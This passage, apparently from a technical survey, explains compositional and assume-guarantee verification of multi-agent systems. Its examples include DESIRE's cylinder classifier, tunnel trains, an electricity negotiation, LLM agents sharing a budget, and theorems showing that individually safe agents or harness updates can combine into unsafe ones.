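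Ge and colleagues found that research on engineering LLM agents focuses most on testing and least on requirements, although a test needs a requirement to check against. Controlled evaluations are common, but there is less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation.

In Claude Research, prose also made faults harder to locate. Users complained that the system missed information that was easy to find, and at first the team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools. With ordinary components, engineers could look for the part that had broken its contract, but a badly chosen query is still valid, and a search tool may return valid results for it. The team found the causes only after it began recording what the agents did at each step in production.

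## Proving system behaviour from the behaviour of its parts

Engineers can use records like those of the Claude Research team to explain a run that has already gone wrong, but a proof can rule out a kind of failure in every run that a design allows. Proving anything directly about several agents is hard because the proof has to cover the inner workings of all of them at once. In compositional verification, the engineer instead proves properties of each component separately, then derives the behaviour of the whole from those properties and the connections between the components. Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur developed a method of this kind for DESIRE in the late 1990s.

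### One level at a time

DESIRE describes a system at several levels. At the top, the cylinder system is a single component, S, and the engineer ignores its contents. One level down, S consists of agent A, agent B and the external world. Below that, agent A consists of four components, one each for own process control, interaction with the world, interaction with other agents and classification.

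The proof follows the same levels. The engineer decides which properties S should have, works out which properties of A, B and the world would guarantee them, and uses the description of the links to prove that they do. The engineer must then prove the properties assumed for A from the properties of A's four components. This continues down to the primitive components, which the engineer checks directly.

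At every level, the engineer may describe a component only by what appears at its interfaces. A property of agent A can mention a request that A sends or an observation that it receives, but not a statement that stays inside its classification component. This rule greatly reduces the number of properties to consider. It also keeps the inside of A out of any proof about S, so a developer can change the inside without changing the proof.

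Few other methods of designing multi-agent systems at the time allowed components to contain other components. In Concurrent METATEM, which describes agents with executable logical formulas, agents cannot be divided this way. Engelfriet and colleagues note that its existing verification method always works on the system as a whole, but say that a single level of their own method would also suit Concurrent METATEM.

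Their own logic adds three operators to the temporal ones, F and G. Cin, Cint and Cout stand for what a component knows at its input, inside it and at its output. Knowledge can be incomplete. Before B's message arrives, A knows neither that the side view is a square nor that it isn't. Another temporal operator, Y, means "at the previous step". With these, the link from B to A becomes a formula:

```
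Y Cout_B to_be_communicated_to(world_info, view(B, square), pos, A)
   → Cin_A communicated_by(world_info, view(B, square), pos, B)
```

In words, if B had the message "my view is a square" at its output one step ago, A now has it at its input. The label "pos" means the statement is true, and "neg" would mean it is false.

### The tree for the cylinder system

S is meant to eventually output, for every type of object, either that the object is of that type or that it isn't. Engelfriet and colleagues call a system that does this successful. A system that denied every type would also meet this definition. Proving that the outputs are correct would require another property, and an assumption that rules out objects like the plug with three different outlines.

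S reaches its goal if either agent delivers the verdicts. The published proof follows A, in the case where A is pro-active and B is reactive. Its properties form a tree:

```
S outputs a verdict
   A's verdict gets from A to S
   A reaches a verdict
      A draws a conclusion unprompted once it has both views
      A gets its own view
         A asks to observe the object
         A's request reaches the world
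         the world responds to requests
         the result reaches A
      A gets B's view
         A asks B for its view
         A's request reaches B
         B answers requests
         B's answer reaches A
```

Each line follows from the lines indented beneath it. Of the ten lines with nothing beneath them, five describe what A, B or the world does, and five describe links.

The proof starts from the behaviour of the components. A eventually outputs a request to observe the object, and a link carries it to the world's input one step later. The world eventually outputs a result for every request it receives, and another link carries the result to A. A's request to B works the same way. Once A has its own view and B's, it eventually outputs a verdict, which a link carries to the output of S. The proof does not depend on how A classifies objects or how B decides what to answer. It does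 require that A still has its own view when B's answer arrives, which needs some care.

B's property also needs a condition. In the published version, B eventually answers every request, but nobody could prove this from B's design alone, because B has to look at the object first and whether it sees anything depends on the world. An engineer could prove that B answers every request *if the world responds to B's own requests to observe*. The world's property covers requests from both agents, so it satisfies this condition when the engineer puts the parts of S together.

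The next step is to prove A's properties, such as "A asks B for its view", from the properties of its components. A's own process control component eventually outputs the statement that A is pro-active, and a link carries this statement to the component for interaction with other agents. When that component receives the statement, it eventually outputs a request for B's view, which another link carries to A's output.

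The classification component is primitive, so the engineer has to examine its rules. Once it knows both views, it must eventually give a verdict on every type of object. A rule that a circle from below and a square from the side mean a cylinder is not enough, because it gives no verdict for a circle and a triangle. If each view can be a circle, a square or a triangle, there are nine pairs of views, so with three types of object the rules must produce 27 verdicts. A short program could check them all. Engelfriet and colleagues leave this check to existing techniques for verifying knowledge-based systems.

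### Sixty-four combinations

The tree covers only one of the 64 ways in which the two agents can be pro-active or reactive in observing, communicating and reasoning. Making an agent reactive removes lines from the tree. If A observes only on request, "A asks to observe the object" no longer holds by itself, and the proof must also show that something prompts A to ask.

Which pairs succeed depends on exactly what prompts a reactive agent. Suppose that an agent with pro-active communication asks the other for its view, while one with reactive communication only answers. An agent that observes reactively looks at the object only when the other asks for its view, and an agent that reasons reactively draws a conclusion only when somebody asks for one. Suppose also that nobody outside the system asks for anything. The 64 pairs then divide as follows:

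| Who asks for the other's view | What else the pair needs | Pairs that reach a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | At least one reasons unprompted | 12 of 16 |
| Only A | A also observes and reasons unprompted | 4 of 16 |
| Only B | B also observes and reasons unprompted | 4 of 16 |
| Neither | Nothing would help | 0 of 16 |

Under these rules, 20 pairs succeed and 44 wait forever. In 15 of the 20, at least one agent is pro-active in everything. The other five succeed because the agents prompt each other. For example, if both agents observe only on request but both ask for the other's view, each request makes the other agent look at the object.

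If a user asks both agents for their conclusions, reasoning no longer requires initiative, and the number of successful pairs rises substantially, to 32. An engineer therefore has to state what the users will do before claiming that a design works.

### When proofs at each level add up

A proof at one level uses only the properties of the parts one level down and the links between them, not the full description of the system, which includes all the rules inside all the agents. But the engineer wants to know whether the goal follows from that full description. Engelfriet and colleagues distinguish the two claims and prove when one implies the other.

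Write T for the description of a component and P for its properties. If the component is primitive, T contains its rules. If it is composed, T contains the links between its parts. A set of properties is *compositionally provable* if each composed component's P follows from its own T together with the P of its parts, and each primitive component's P follows from its T alone. For agent A, this means:

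```
T(A) + P(own process control) + P(world interaction)
     + P(agent interaction) + P(classification)   entails   P(A)
```

The set is *globally provable* if each component's P follows from its own T and the T of everything nested inside it, at every depth, without using intermediate properties.

Compositional provability implies global provability if the entailment relation, the rule for what follows from what, is reflexive and transitive. Entailment is reflexive if every set of statements entails each statement in it. It is transitive if T entails W whenever T entails everything in U and U entails W.

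Any entailment relation that is reflexive and transitive is also monotonic, which means that adding statements never removes a conclusion. Suppose that V entails a conclusion and that W contains all of V. W entails V by reflexivity, and V entails the conclusion, so W entails it too by transitivity.

The proof of the theorem starts from the full description of agent A, which contains the descriptions of its four components. Those descriptions entail the components' properties, so by monotonicity the full description of A entails them too. It also contains A's links, so it entails everything used in the proof of A's properties. By transitivity, it entails A's properties. The same argument then works one level up, for S, and would work for any number of levels.

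Entailment in ordinary logic is reflexive and transitive, so an engineer who uses it can combine proofs from different levels of the system without further checks. But a DESIRE specification does not have its ordinary logical meaning.

### Information that persists

A DESIRE specification gives only the changes, and everything else stays as it was. This convention is called default persistence, and it means the designer doesn't have to write rules at every step to keep things the same. For example, if A receives "circle" at step 3 and nothing alters it, A still has "circle" at step 7, when B's answer arrives.

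Conclusions reached this way depend on what the specification leaves out. If nothing in the description of A's classification component removes "square" once it is there, the default conclusion is that "square" stays forever. Adding the description of a link that replaces a view whenever B sends a correction removes that conclusion. The entailment relation is therefore not monotonic, so it cannot be both reflexive and transitive, and the theorem does not apply. An engineer could correctly prove a property of the component and find that it fails in the complete system.

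Engelfriet and colleagues repair this by rewriting the specification so that it states the persistence explicitly. They adapt a technique from logic programming, Clark's completion, and call their version temporal completion. Each set of rules about a piece of information becomes one statement of exactly when the information is present. For the link from the world to A, the completed statement amounts to this:

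> A has the observation "circle" exactly when, one step ago, either the world output "circle" for A, or A already had that observation and the world did not output "not a circle".

The exception is now part of the description, so ordinary logic gives the intended results and the theorem applies again.

Completing each component separately is safe only if all the rules about a given piece of information belong to the same component. Suppose B and a newly added camera could both put "square" at A's input, with their rules in different components. One completed statement would amount to "A has 'square' exactly when B sent it", and the other to "A has 'square' exactly when the camera sent it". If only B sends it, the statements contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything, including that the system works. DESIRE avoids this by always keeping such rules in the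 same component.

Explicit persistence also preserves conclusions that should be withdrawn. Suppose B first reports a circle, so A concludes that the object is a sphere, and B then corrects its report to a square. In the completed description, "sphere" would remain at A's output. A running DESIRE component withdraws a conclusion when the facts behind it change, so the engineer has to add a matching rule, which makes "sphere" unknown once the two circles are no longer both present.

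### Negotiating over electricity

Brazier and colleagues applied the method to a negotiation over electricity, in which one agent acts for the supplier and many others for its customers. The supplier wants to reduce a peak in demand, so it offers rewards to customers who promise to use less. Brazier and colleagues argue that a strict protocol gives a negotiation enough structure to make analysis manageable. One such protocol is monotonic concession, under which each side must either repeat its last offer or improve it for the other side. Here, the supplier never lowers a reward, and a customer never withdraws or shrinks a promised cut.

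A small negotiation of this type is enough to follow the argument. Thirteen households are each expected to use 10 units of electricity in the evening, 130 in total, but the supplier can comfortably deliver only 100. It is willing to accept 5 per cent more than that. It offers a reward to every household that cuts its use by 40 per cent, or 4 units. The reward starts at 10 and may never exceed 30. After each round the supplier calculates a new reward:

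```
new reward = reward + β × overuse × (1 − reward / maximum) × reward
```

Overuse is the expected excess as a fraction of what the supplier can deliver. The parameter β, here 2, controls how quickly the reward rises. The supplier stops when the overuse is acceptable or when the reward would rise by 1 or less.

In the first round, no household accepts a reward of 10. The overuse is 0.3, so the reward rises by 2 × 0.3 × (1 − 10/30) × 10 = 4, to 14. Five households accept 14, reducing expected use to 110 and the overuse to 0.1. The reward then rises by 2 × 0.1 × (1 − 14/30) × 14, or about 1.5, to 15.5. Two more households accept, expected use falls to 102, and the negotiation ends.

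Three properties of the whole system are worth proving: the negotiation ends, no offer gets worse, and the final overuse is acceptable. The second follows directly from a property of each agent. Since households keep their promises, expected use never rises from one round to the next.

Proving that the negotiation ends requires further properties of the parts. Every customer must reply to every announcement, and the links must deliver both announcements and replies, or the supplier might wait forever. Once it has all the replies, the supplier must either stop or announce a reward more than 1 higher than the last. The reward starts at 10 and can never exceed 30, so there are at most 19 increases. In general, the number of increases is smaller than the difference between the maximum and the starting reward.

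This limit holds for any households and is usually generous. If the eight households that turned down 14 never accept anything, the overuse stays at 0.1 and the reward rises to 24.6 in nine increases. The next increase would be only 0.9, so the supplier stops.

The argument also holds for a supplier that offers different rewards for different cuts, as long as it continues only when at least one reward rises by more than 1 and none falls. The sum of the gaps between each reward's starting value and its maximum then limits the number of rounds. For example, three rewards that each start 20 below their maximum allow fewer than 60 rounds of increases.

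Writing out the proof shows that the factor (1 − reward / maximum) is guaranteed to keep the reward below the maximum only if β × overuse is at most 1. With β at 10, an overuse of 0.3 and a maximum of 30, a reward of 20 would jump to 40. The engineer has to limit β or add a rule that caps the reward at 30.

The proof guarantees that the negotiation ends, but not that the result is acceptable. In the case with eight stubborn households, it ends with expected use still at 110. For an acceptable result, at least seven of the thirteen households must accept a reward that the supplier will reach. Whether they do depends on their preferences, so the supplier would need evidence about its customers to show that the result will be acceptable.

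### Where the properties come from

In both examples, the properties were fairly easy to guess. When a finished design has no written requirements, finding the properties can be harder than proving them. *Specification of Behavioural Requirements within Compositional Multi-Agent System Design* (Herlea, Jonker and colleagues, 1999) recommends writing requirements during design, first for the system, then for each agent, then for each component inside it. The engineer who later verifies the system then already has the tree of properties and only has to find the proofs.

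Their example is a system that tells users about new material on the World Wide Web. An interview with the client produced the requirement that the user "needs to be kept 'aware'" of relevant new information. The designers made this more precise in stages by identifying the inputs and outputs, such as a user's declared area of interest, and specifying the order of events. The resulting requirement was that a user who has declared an interest and not withdrawn it is notified just after new information on it appears.

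The final step, which turned the requirement into a formula, lost part of it. The formula requires the information to reach the user at some later time but sets no limit on how much later, so a system that delivered the news a year late would satisfy it. A valid proof of the formula would therefore not show that the system does what the client wanted. Herlea and colleagues recommend comparing requirements with scenarios, which are sample sequences of events agreed with the client. Their scenarios list events in order but without times, so a comparison would probably not reveal this gap either.

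### What survives a replacement

The strongest practical argument for the method is that engineers can reuse proofs. If a modified component has the same properties as the old one, every higher-level proof still holds. For example, if an engineer rewrites A's classification component, they have to prove again that it gives a verdict on every type once it has both views, but the rest of the proof for A and the whole proof for S still stand. Engelfriet and colleagues suggest that a library of reusable components should also store each component's properties and the logical relations between them. Another benefit is that proving properties of a general-purpose model forces engineers to find the assumptions under which it works.

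When a language model takes over the classification, only one line of the proof loses its support. The other lines, including the argument that A obtains both views, still hold, so the engineer knows exactly which claim needs new evidence.

Reuse depends on the new component having the same properties, and a seemingly harmless change can remove one. If a new version of B ignores requests while it is busy, "B answers requests" is no longer true. Testing B on its own, with one request at a time, might never reveal this.

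A larger problem is that the formula for the link from B to A assumes that a message at B's output is always at A's input one step later. On a real network, messages get lost, so the formula is false and the conclusions derived from it no longer hold. The engineer can repair the proof by assuming only that a message sent repeatedly eventually arrives, and by redesigning A to repeat its request until it has an answer. B must also answer every repetition, because its answers can get lost too. These changes give a new proof of "A gets B's view", and everything above it in the tree stays as it was. The logic also assumes a single sequence of time steps for the whole system, which agents on separate machines do not naturally share.

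The proofs are about the design, so they apply to a program only if it behaves as the design specifies. DESIRE's tools make a mismatch less likely by generating a prototype from the specification, but a developer who then rewrites the prototype for speed may introduce one.

Finally, people wrote these proofs by hand, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The example itself contains one. In the links inside agent A, as Engelfriet and colleagues print them, the connection from the component that handles observations to the classification component changes "A's view" into "B's view". Taken literally, it would label the circle that A saw from below as the view from the side. The classification component would never receive A's view, and the proof that A reaches a verdict would fail. This is almost certainly a typing error that most readers would correct without noticing, but a program that checked the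 proof would have caught it. Engelfriet and colleagues left tools to help engineers construct such proofs for future work.

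## Assumptions between agents, and safe parts that form an unsafe system

People wrote the proofs for the cylinder system by hand and had to think of every intermediate property. A model checker searches the system's states automatically, but the number of states grows so fast with the number of agents that even a few agents can exhaust a computer's memory. To avoid this, engineers check each agent separately under an assumption about how the others behave, then check that the others do behave that way. If they skip the second check, the system can fail even though every agent passed its own test.

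### Ten trains and a tunnel

*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) uses a standard example in which several trains share one tunnel. Each train has three states: waiting at the entrance, in the tunnel, or away. A controller runs a light that is either red or green for one particular train, so with n trains the controller has n + 1 states. A train can enter or leave the tunnel only while the light is green for it. The controller turns the light green for a waiting train and back to red once that train is away.

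A state of the whole system combines one state from each train and one from the controller, so there are up to 3ⁿ(n + 1) of them. Ten trains give up to 59,049 × 11 = 649,539 system states, although the separate parts have only 41 states between them. Twenty trains give up to about 73 billion. This growth is called state explosion. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) explain in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* that it happens because the size of a system is the product of the sizes of its components.

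Some of the combinations never occur, because the light lets at most one train into the tunnel at a time. Ten trains still have 16,384 reachable states, and the number more than doubles with each extra train, reaching about 32.5 million for twenty.

### Checking one train at a time

To prove that two trains are never in the tunnel together, an engineer only needs to prove that the light is green for each train whenever that train is in the tunnel, because the light can be green for only one train at a time. Train 3 cannot ensure this alone, since the light might change while it is inside. The engineer therefore assumes that once the light is green for train 3, it stays green until train 3 is away.

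The assume-guarantee rule shows how to use such an assumption. Its notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also satisfies property P.

```
⟨A⟩    M1      ⟨P⟩    M1 ensures P if its surroundings satisfy A
⟨true⟩ M2      ⟨A⟩    M2 ensures A whatever its surroundings do
---------------------------------------------------------------
⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩    M1 and M2 together ensure P
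```

Here M1 is train 3 and M2 is the controller. The assumption distinguishes only two situations, whether or not train 3 has a green light, so checking the train means searching at most 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The controller has 11 states, and no step in its design ends a train's green light before that train is away. Repeating both checks for all ten trains covers a few hundred states at most, instead of 649,539.

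The rule is sound, meaning that its conclusion is true whenever both checks succeed. It is also complete, meaning that if the conclusion is true, both checks succeed for some assumption. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu point out that completeness is trivial here, because M2 itself can serve as the assumption. That would mean checking M1 and M2 together again, so the rule saves work only if the assumption is much smaller than M2.

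### When each agent relies on the other

The controller's guarantee holds whatever the trains do. Agents in a conversation usually depend on each other, but the basic rule does not let M2 assume anything about M1 in return.

The deadlocked Advisor and Registrar show why this needs care. The Advisor eventually sends a plan if the Registrar eventually makes a booking, and the Registrar eventually makes a booking if the Advisor eventually sends a plan. Both statements are true, but an engineer who used each to justify the assumption in the other would conclude that the plan and the booking both arrive, when neither agent ever sends anything.

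The same kind of argument works for some other properties. Suppose each agent sends only valid course codes as long as it has received only valid ones. If an invalid code ever appeared, there would be a first step at which one did. The agent that sent it would have received only valid codes until then, so it would have broken its own guarantee. Therefore, no invalid code can appear.

This argument is sound because each agent relies only on what the other did at earlier steps. If the Advisor's guarantee at a step relied on the Registrar's guarantee at the same step, and vice versa, both agents could send an invalid code at the same time without either breaking its contract. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) describes an operator that expresses the safe version: q "constrains" p if p holds at every step where q has held at all earlier steps.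 So p must hold at the first step, which has no earlier steps to rely on. The deadlock argument fails there because neither agent has sent anything yet.

Abd Elkader (2016), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses a rule with three checks, where g1 describes what M1 does and g2 what M2 does:

```
M1 ensures g1 up to step k if g2 held up to step k − 1
M2 ensures g2 up to step k if g1 held up to step k − 1
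g1 and g2 together imply P
------------------------------------------------------
M1 ∥ M2 ensures P
```

Other versions add a condition on the guarantees instead. Maier (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, calls one such condition "non-blockingness" and shows that it makes an inductive proof possible. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) requires that if a run so far can still satisfy one component's guarantee, then that run plus one more step can still satisfy the other component's assumption. This keeps a component out of what the paper calls a "one-way street", a state that breaks no rule yet but leaves no way to keep the rules later. An Advisor would enter one by accepting a booking that made every valid plan impossible.

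Completeness is harder to achieve for circular rules. Namjoshi and Trefler found that several rules in practical use cannot prove some true properties, mostly liveness properties, and added auxiliary assertions to obtain a rule that can. According to Abd Elkader, the impossibility result in Maier's *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete* (2003) concerns engineers who start from guarantees they already know and combine them. An engineer who starts from the goal and looks for suitable assumptions can have a rule that is both sound and complete. *Automated circular assume-guarantee reasoning with N-way decomposition and alphabet refinement*, by Abd Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues, extends the approach from two components to many.

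### What a group of agents can bring about

These properties concern everything a system might do. When agents make choices, an engineer may also want to know what they can achieve. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group C have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. In an example from Mikulski and colleagues, ⟨⟨taxi⟩⟩G¬fatality means that a driverless taxi can drive so that nobody is ever killed, and ⟨⟨taxi, passenger⟩⟩F destination means that the taxi and its passenger can reach the destination together.

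Checking such a claim involves searching strategies as well as states. An agent with ten states and two choices in each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, even if it ignores the past, and three such agents have about a billion joint strategies. Realistically, an agent must also base its choices on what it can see itself, not on the state of the whole system.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, describes how model checking becomes harder for multi-agent systems. For a single agent, standard model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model. For several agents running together, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their descriptions, and every known method for such problems can take exponential time. For ATL*, the more expressive version of ATL, model checking takes doubly exponential time. If agents cannot see each other's states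 but remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can settle every case, even in plain ATL. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for LLM agents, which do not observe each other's reasoning. Of the 38 studies in their review, two verified multi-agent systems, both by treating the whole system as one automaton.

Mikulski and colleagues propose two schemes that break up the problem. In one, which can be called the individual scheme, the engineer gives each agent in the group its own goal, stated in variables the agent can see, and an assumption about its surroundings. The model checker then has to show that the agent can achieve its goal in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption, and that the nearby agents satisfy it. If both hold for every agent, the group can achieve all the goals at once. The scheme is sound because the assumption allows everything the real surroundings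 can do, and a strategy that succeeds against a range of behaviour also succeeds against any part of that range.

It is not complete, as two trains are enough to show. Together they can arrange for both to use the tunnel again and again: after leaving, each stays away until the light has turned green for the other. But train 1 cannot achieve this for itself. If train 2 does not cooperate, the light may stay green for train 2 forever. A different assumption would not help, because the surroundings really can behave that way. The scheme therefore cannot prove a claim that is true of the pair. (It can prove that the light keeps turning green for each train in turn. Train 2 can see the light and can ensure that train 1 gets its turn, but it cannot see where train 1 is.)

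The group scheme lets the engineer divide the agents into smaller groups, each with a joint strategy. If both trains are in one group, the proof succeeds. The scheme is sound and complete, though Mikulski and colleagues call the completeness "rather weak", because in the worst case the engineer has to put all the agents into a single group and check the whole problem at once.

### How much time it saves

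To test the schemes, Mikulski and colleagues modelled robots that carry packages from a production line to a storage area without running out of energy. For the individual scheme, they guessed that the first robot could deliver a package alone, so the others only had to keep their energy above zero. For the group scheme, they lowered the energy until robots might have to work in pairs. The times below are for a depth-first strategy search.

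| Scheme | Robots, locations, starting energy | States, whole system | Time, whole system | States, with assumptions | Time, with assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 s | 9,116 | under 0.01 s |
| Individual | 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timed out | 27,000 | under 0.01 s |
| Individual | 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | 440,000 | under 0.01 s |
| Individual | 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | 520,000 | timed out |
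| Group | 2, 4, 2 | 3,409 | under 0.01 s | 3,409 | under 0.01 s |
| Group | 4, 3, 1 | out of memory | – | 48,000 | under 0.01 s |
| Group | 6, 3, 1 | out of memory | – | 580,000 | 0.36 s |
| Group | 8, 3, 1 | out of memory | – | timed out | – |

With two robots, the group scheme doesn't reduce the work, because the only pair is the whole team. In the other cases, the assumptions make it possible to check a few more robots before the computation becomes impractical. The running time of depth-first search is also unpredictable, because the search can find a working strategy almost at once or miss it for hours. This may be why 440,000 states took almost no time and 520,000 took too long.

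Mikulski and colleagues also tried a faster, approximate method that may leave the answer undecided. It was undecided for the whole system with two robots, but gave a definite yes for the individual goals in up to 58 seconds. It remained undecided for pairs of robots. The method works well for single agents and poorly for groups, so dividing a problem into individual goals can change the result from undecided to yes as well as save time.

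The other test is an election in which a coercer may punish voters. Each voter votes for one of two candidates and then shows the coercer the vote or refuses. The claim is that voter 1 can make sure that she is never punished unless she voted for candidate 1. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, wrote the assumption by hand, as a simplified coercer. Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga (2022), in *STV+AGR*, present a tool that generates it automatically. These are the times for the approximate method, which gave a definite yes whenever it finished:

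| Voters | States, whole system | States, with assumption | Tool: whole / with assumption | Handwritten: whole / with assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12,167 | 1,127 | 0.8 s / under 0.1 s | 0.8 s / under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | 7,889 | out of memory / 0.8 s | 30 s / 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 55,200 | out of memory / 11 s | over 2 hours / 8 s |
| 6 | – | 386,000 | not tested | over 2 hours / 135 s |
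| 7 | – | – | not tested | over 2 hours / over 2 hours |

Each extra voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the whole system and by 7 in the version with the assumption. The number still grows exponentially with the assumption, reaching about 2.7 million states with seven voters. Voter 1 can satisfy the claim simply by voting for candidate 1, so the test measures speed and shows little about whether an election is safe from coercion.

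### Why the assumption is the hard part

The 2023 paper by Mikulski and colleagues and the paper on the tool both identify finding the right assumptions as the main obstacle. In the train example, an engineer might assume that the light is always green for train 3. The train passes its check under that assumption, but the controller does not satisfy it. If the engineer assumes nothing about the light, the controller passes trivially, but the train fails because the light might change while the train is in the tunnel. A useful assumption has to be strong enough for the train to pass, weak enough for the controller to satisfy, and small. In the individual and group schemes, the engineer also has to divide up the goal. If the first robot had too little energy to deliver a package alone, the proof would fail even if the team could deliver it together.

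Programs can search for assumptions. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe a method based on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking questions about it. It works roughly like this:

1. The algorithm asks whether particular sequences of events could lead M1 to violate the property, and the model checker answers by simulating each sequence on M1.
2. From the answers, the algorithm proposes an assumption.
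3. The model checker tests whether M1 ensures the property under that assumption. If not, the counterexample goes back to the algorithm, which revises its proposal.
4. The model checker tests whether M2 satisfies the assumption. If it does, the proof is finished.
5. If M2 does not, the program runs M2's offending sequence on M1. If M1 then violates the property, the system has a real fault. If not, the assumption was too strict, and the algorithm revises it.

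For finite components, the process always ends with a proof or a real fault, because the proposed assumptions move towards the weakest one, which allows exactly the environments in which M1 keeps the property.

Circular proofs need two assumptions that fit each other. In an example from Abd Elkader, M1 can perform a step that g1 forbids, after a sequence that g2 allows. Either g1 must allow the step or g2 must forbid the sequence, and each choice affects the other component's check. Abd Elkader's program records both options as a logical constraint and uses a solver to find the smallest pair of assumptions that satisfies all the constraints so far. In every example, the two assumptions together were smaller than the single assumption that L* found for the basic rule.

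All of these methods need a model of each component that a computer can search. No such model exists for an LLM agent, so engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning only for what surrounds the language model or for limits that a program enforces on it. (Contracts that hold only with a certain probability are another option, with rules of their own.)

### Two agents and one budget

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a small example of what goes wrong without the second check. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Each agent sees only its own part of the system.

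| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that $45,000 is within $100,000 | Checks that $60,000 is within $100,000 | $0 |
| 2 | Pays $45,000 | Pays $60,000 | $105,000 |

Both checks are correct, yet the system is $5,000 over its limit. Database researchers call this write skew. Testing A and B separately would never reveal it.

In assume-guarantee terms, A's check shows that the total stays within the limit *if B spends nothing*, and B's check makes the same assumption about A. Nobody has shown that either assumption is true. The circular rule does not help, because both agents stayed within the limit at every earlier step and then exceeded it together in the next.

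A contract that gives each agent a fixed share restores the proof. Write a and b for the amounts that the agents have spent:

```
A ensures   a ≤ 40,000     (assuming nothing about B)
B ensures   b ≤ 60,000     (assuming nothing about A)
therefore   a + b ≤ 100,000
```

An engineer can now check each agent alone, and the last line combines the two results. The proof holds for payments in any order, including simultaneous ones. It also holds if a language model makes the decisions, as long as the payment software refuses anything above the agent's share. A new version of agent B can replace the old one without a new proof if the software enforces the same share.

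These shares remove some flexibility, because A can never make its $45,000 purchase, even when B spends nothing. Shares of $45,000 and $55,000 would block B's purchase instead. Every division blocks at least one of the two purchases, because together they cost $105,000.

Sterling's own solution avoids this by having the agents only propose payments, which a "meta-agent" that can see the whole budget accepts or rejects in turn. If A's proposal comes first, the meta-agent accepts it and rejects B's, and if A proposes nothing, B can spend its $60,000. The meta-agent is an ordinary program that checks a list of conditions, so the limit holds whatever the language models propose. But every payment must now pass through one component, and Sterling's guarantee covers only safety, so it does not ensure that an agent ever gets to spend anything.

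Either proof covers only what the software records. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the system records a payment as within budget although the service charged additional fees. To cover that case, the engineer must also assume that the recorded amounts are the amounts actually charged, and needs some evidence for this from outside the proof.

Contracts for LLM agents can state such dependencies explicitly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees it issues refunds only within the authorised limit, assuming a policy service supplies valid information about that limit. If the service supplies a limit that is too high, the agent can refund too much without breaking its contract. To claim that no customer ever gets too large a refund, an engineer also has to check the policy service.

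### Three capabilities and a theorem

The budget case is an example of a more general problem. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) proves a theorem about agents that combine their capabilities. In Spera's model, rules specify which capabilities lead to which others, and a rule can require several capabilities at once. A set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never leads to a forbidden capability.

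The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one, and its proof is a single example with three capabilities and one rule. Suppose agent A can read customer records and agent B can send email outside the company. The forbidden capability is leaking customer data, and the rule is that reading records and sending email together make a leak possible. The two agents can therefore leak data together, although neither can alone.

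It is essential that the rule requires several capabilities together, because if every rule required only one, anything the agents could reach together could already be reached by one of them alone. Spera also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks with multiple tools contained a step that required several capabilities together. Most such steps are harmless. For example, finding the cheapest combination of flight and hotel requires the prices of both.

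Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new, since the same effect appears in logic programming and Petri nets, and security specialists have long known that attackers can combine permissions. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents. The paper concludes that validating components individually before combining them gives no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully designers build them.

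That conclusion is too broad, because the theorem shows only that agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. A stricter rule for each agent can still guarantee that the group is safe. For example, if no agent may send email outside the company, no group of them can leak data by email, because the group lacks one of the two capabilities that a leak requires. An engineer can check this rule for each agent separately. This follows from another result in the same paper, that every subset of a safe set is safe. If every agent's capabilities lie within one safe set that the engineer has chosen, their combined capabilities also lie within it and are therefore safe. Similarly, an engineer can keep the agents within a total budget by giving each a fixed share.

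Spera's paper also gives a direct test for a group, in which the engineer pools the agents' capabilities and applies the rules to the pool. This takes time proportional to the size of the rule list. Listing every minimal dangerous combination in advance is much harder, but the engineer would have to do it only once per rule list.

The theorem therefore rules out arguments that examine the parts in isolation, but not those that also cover the connections between them. The assume-guarantee rule has always covered the connection, since the engineer must show that one component satisfies what the other assumes. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) gives a general form of this result, in which connecting certified components produces a certified system if the wiring between them has its own certificate. Spera objects that assume-guarantee reasoning covers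 a fixed set of components and a property chosen in advance, whereas agents may keep acquiring capabilities. That is a practical difficulty, because somebody has to repeat the check whenever the set of agents or the list of rules changes.

### Updates that are safe one at a time

The parts of a single LLM agent can also be safe separately but unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose harness changes as the system adds memories, instructions, skills and tools based on experience. In its example, one update to the instructions adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and an update to the memory adds a bank account. Because an existing rule gives authorised people access to stored accounts, Bob can reach the account once both updates are made, but not after either one alone.

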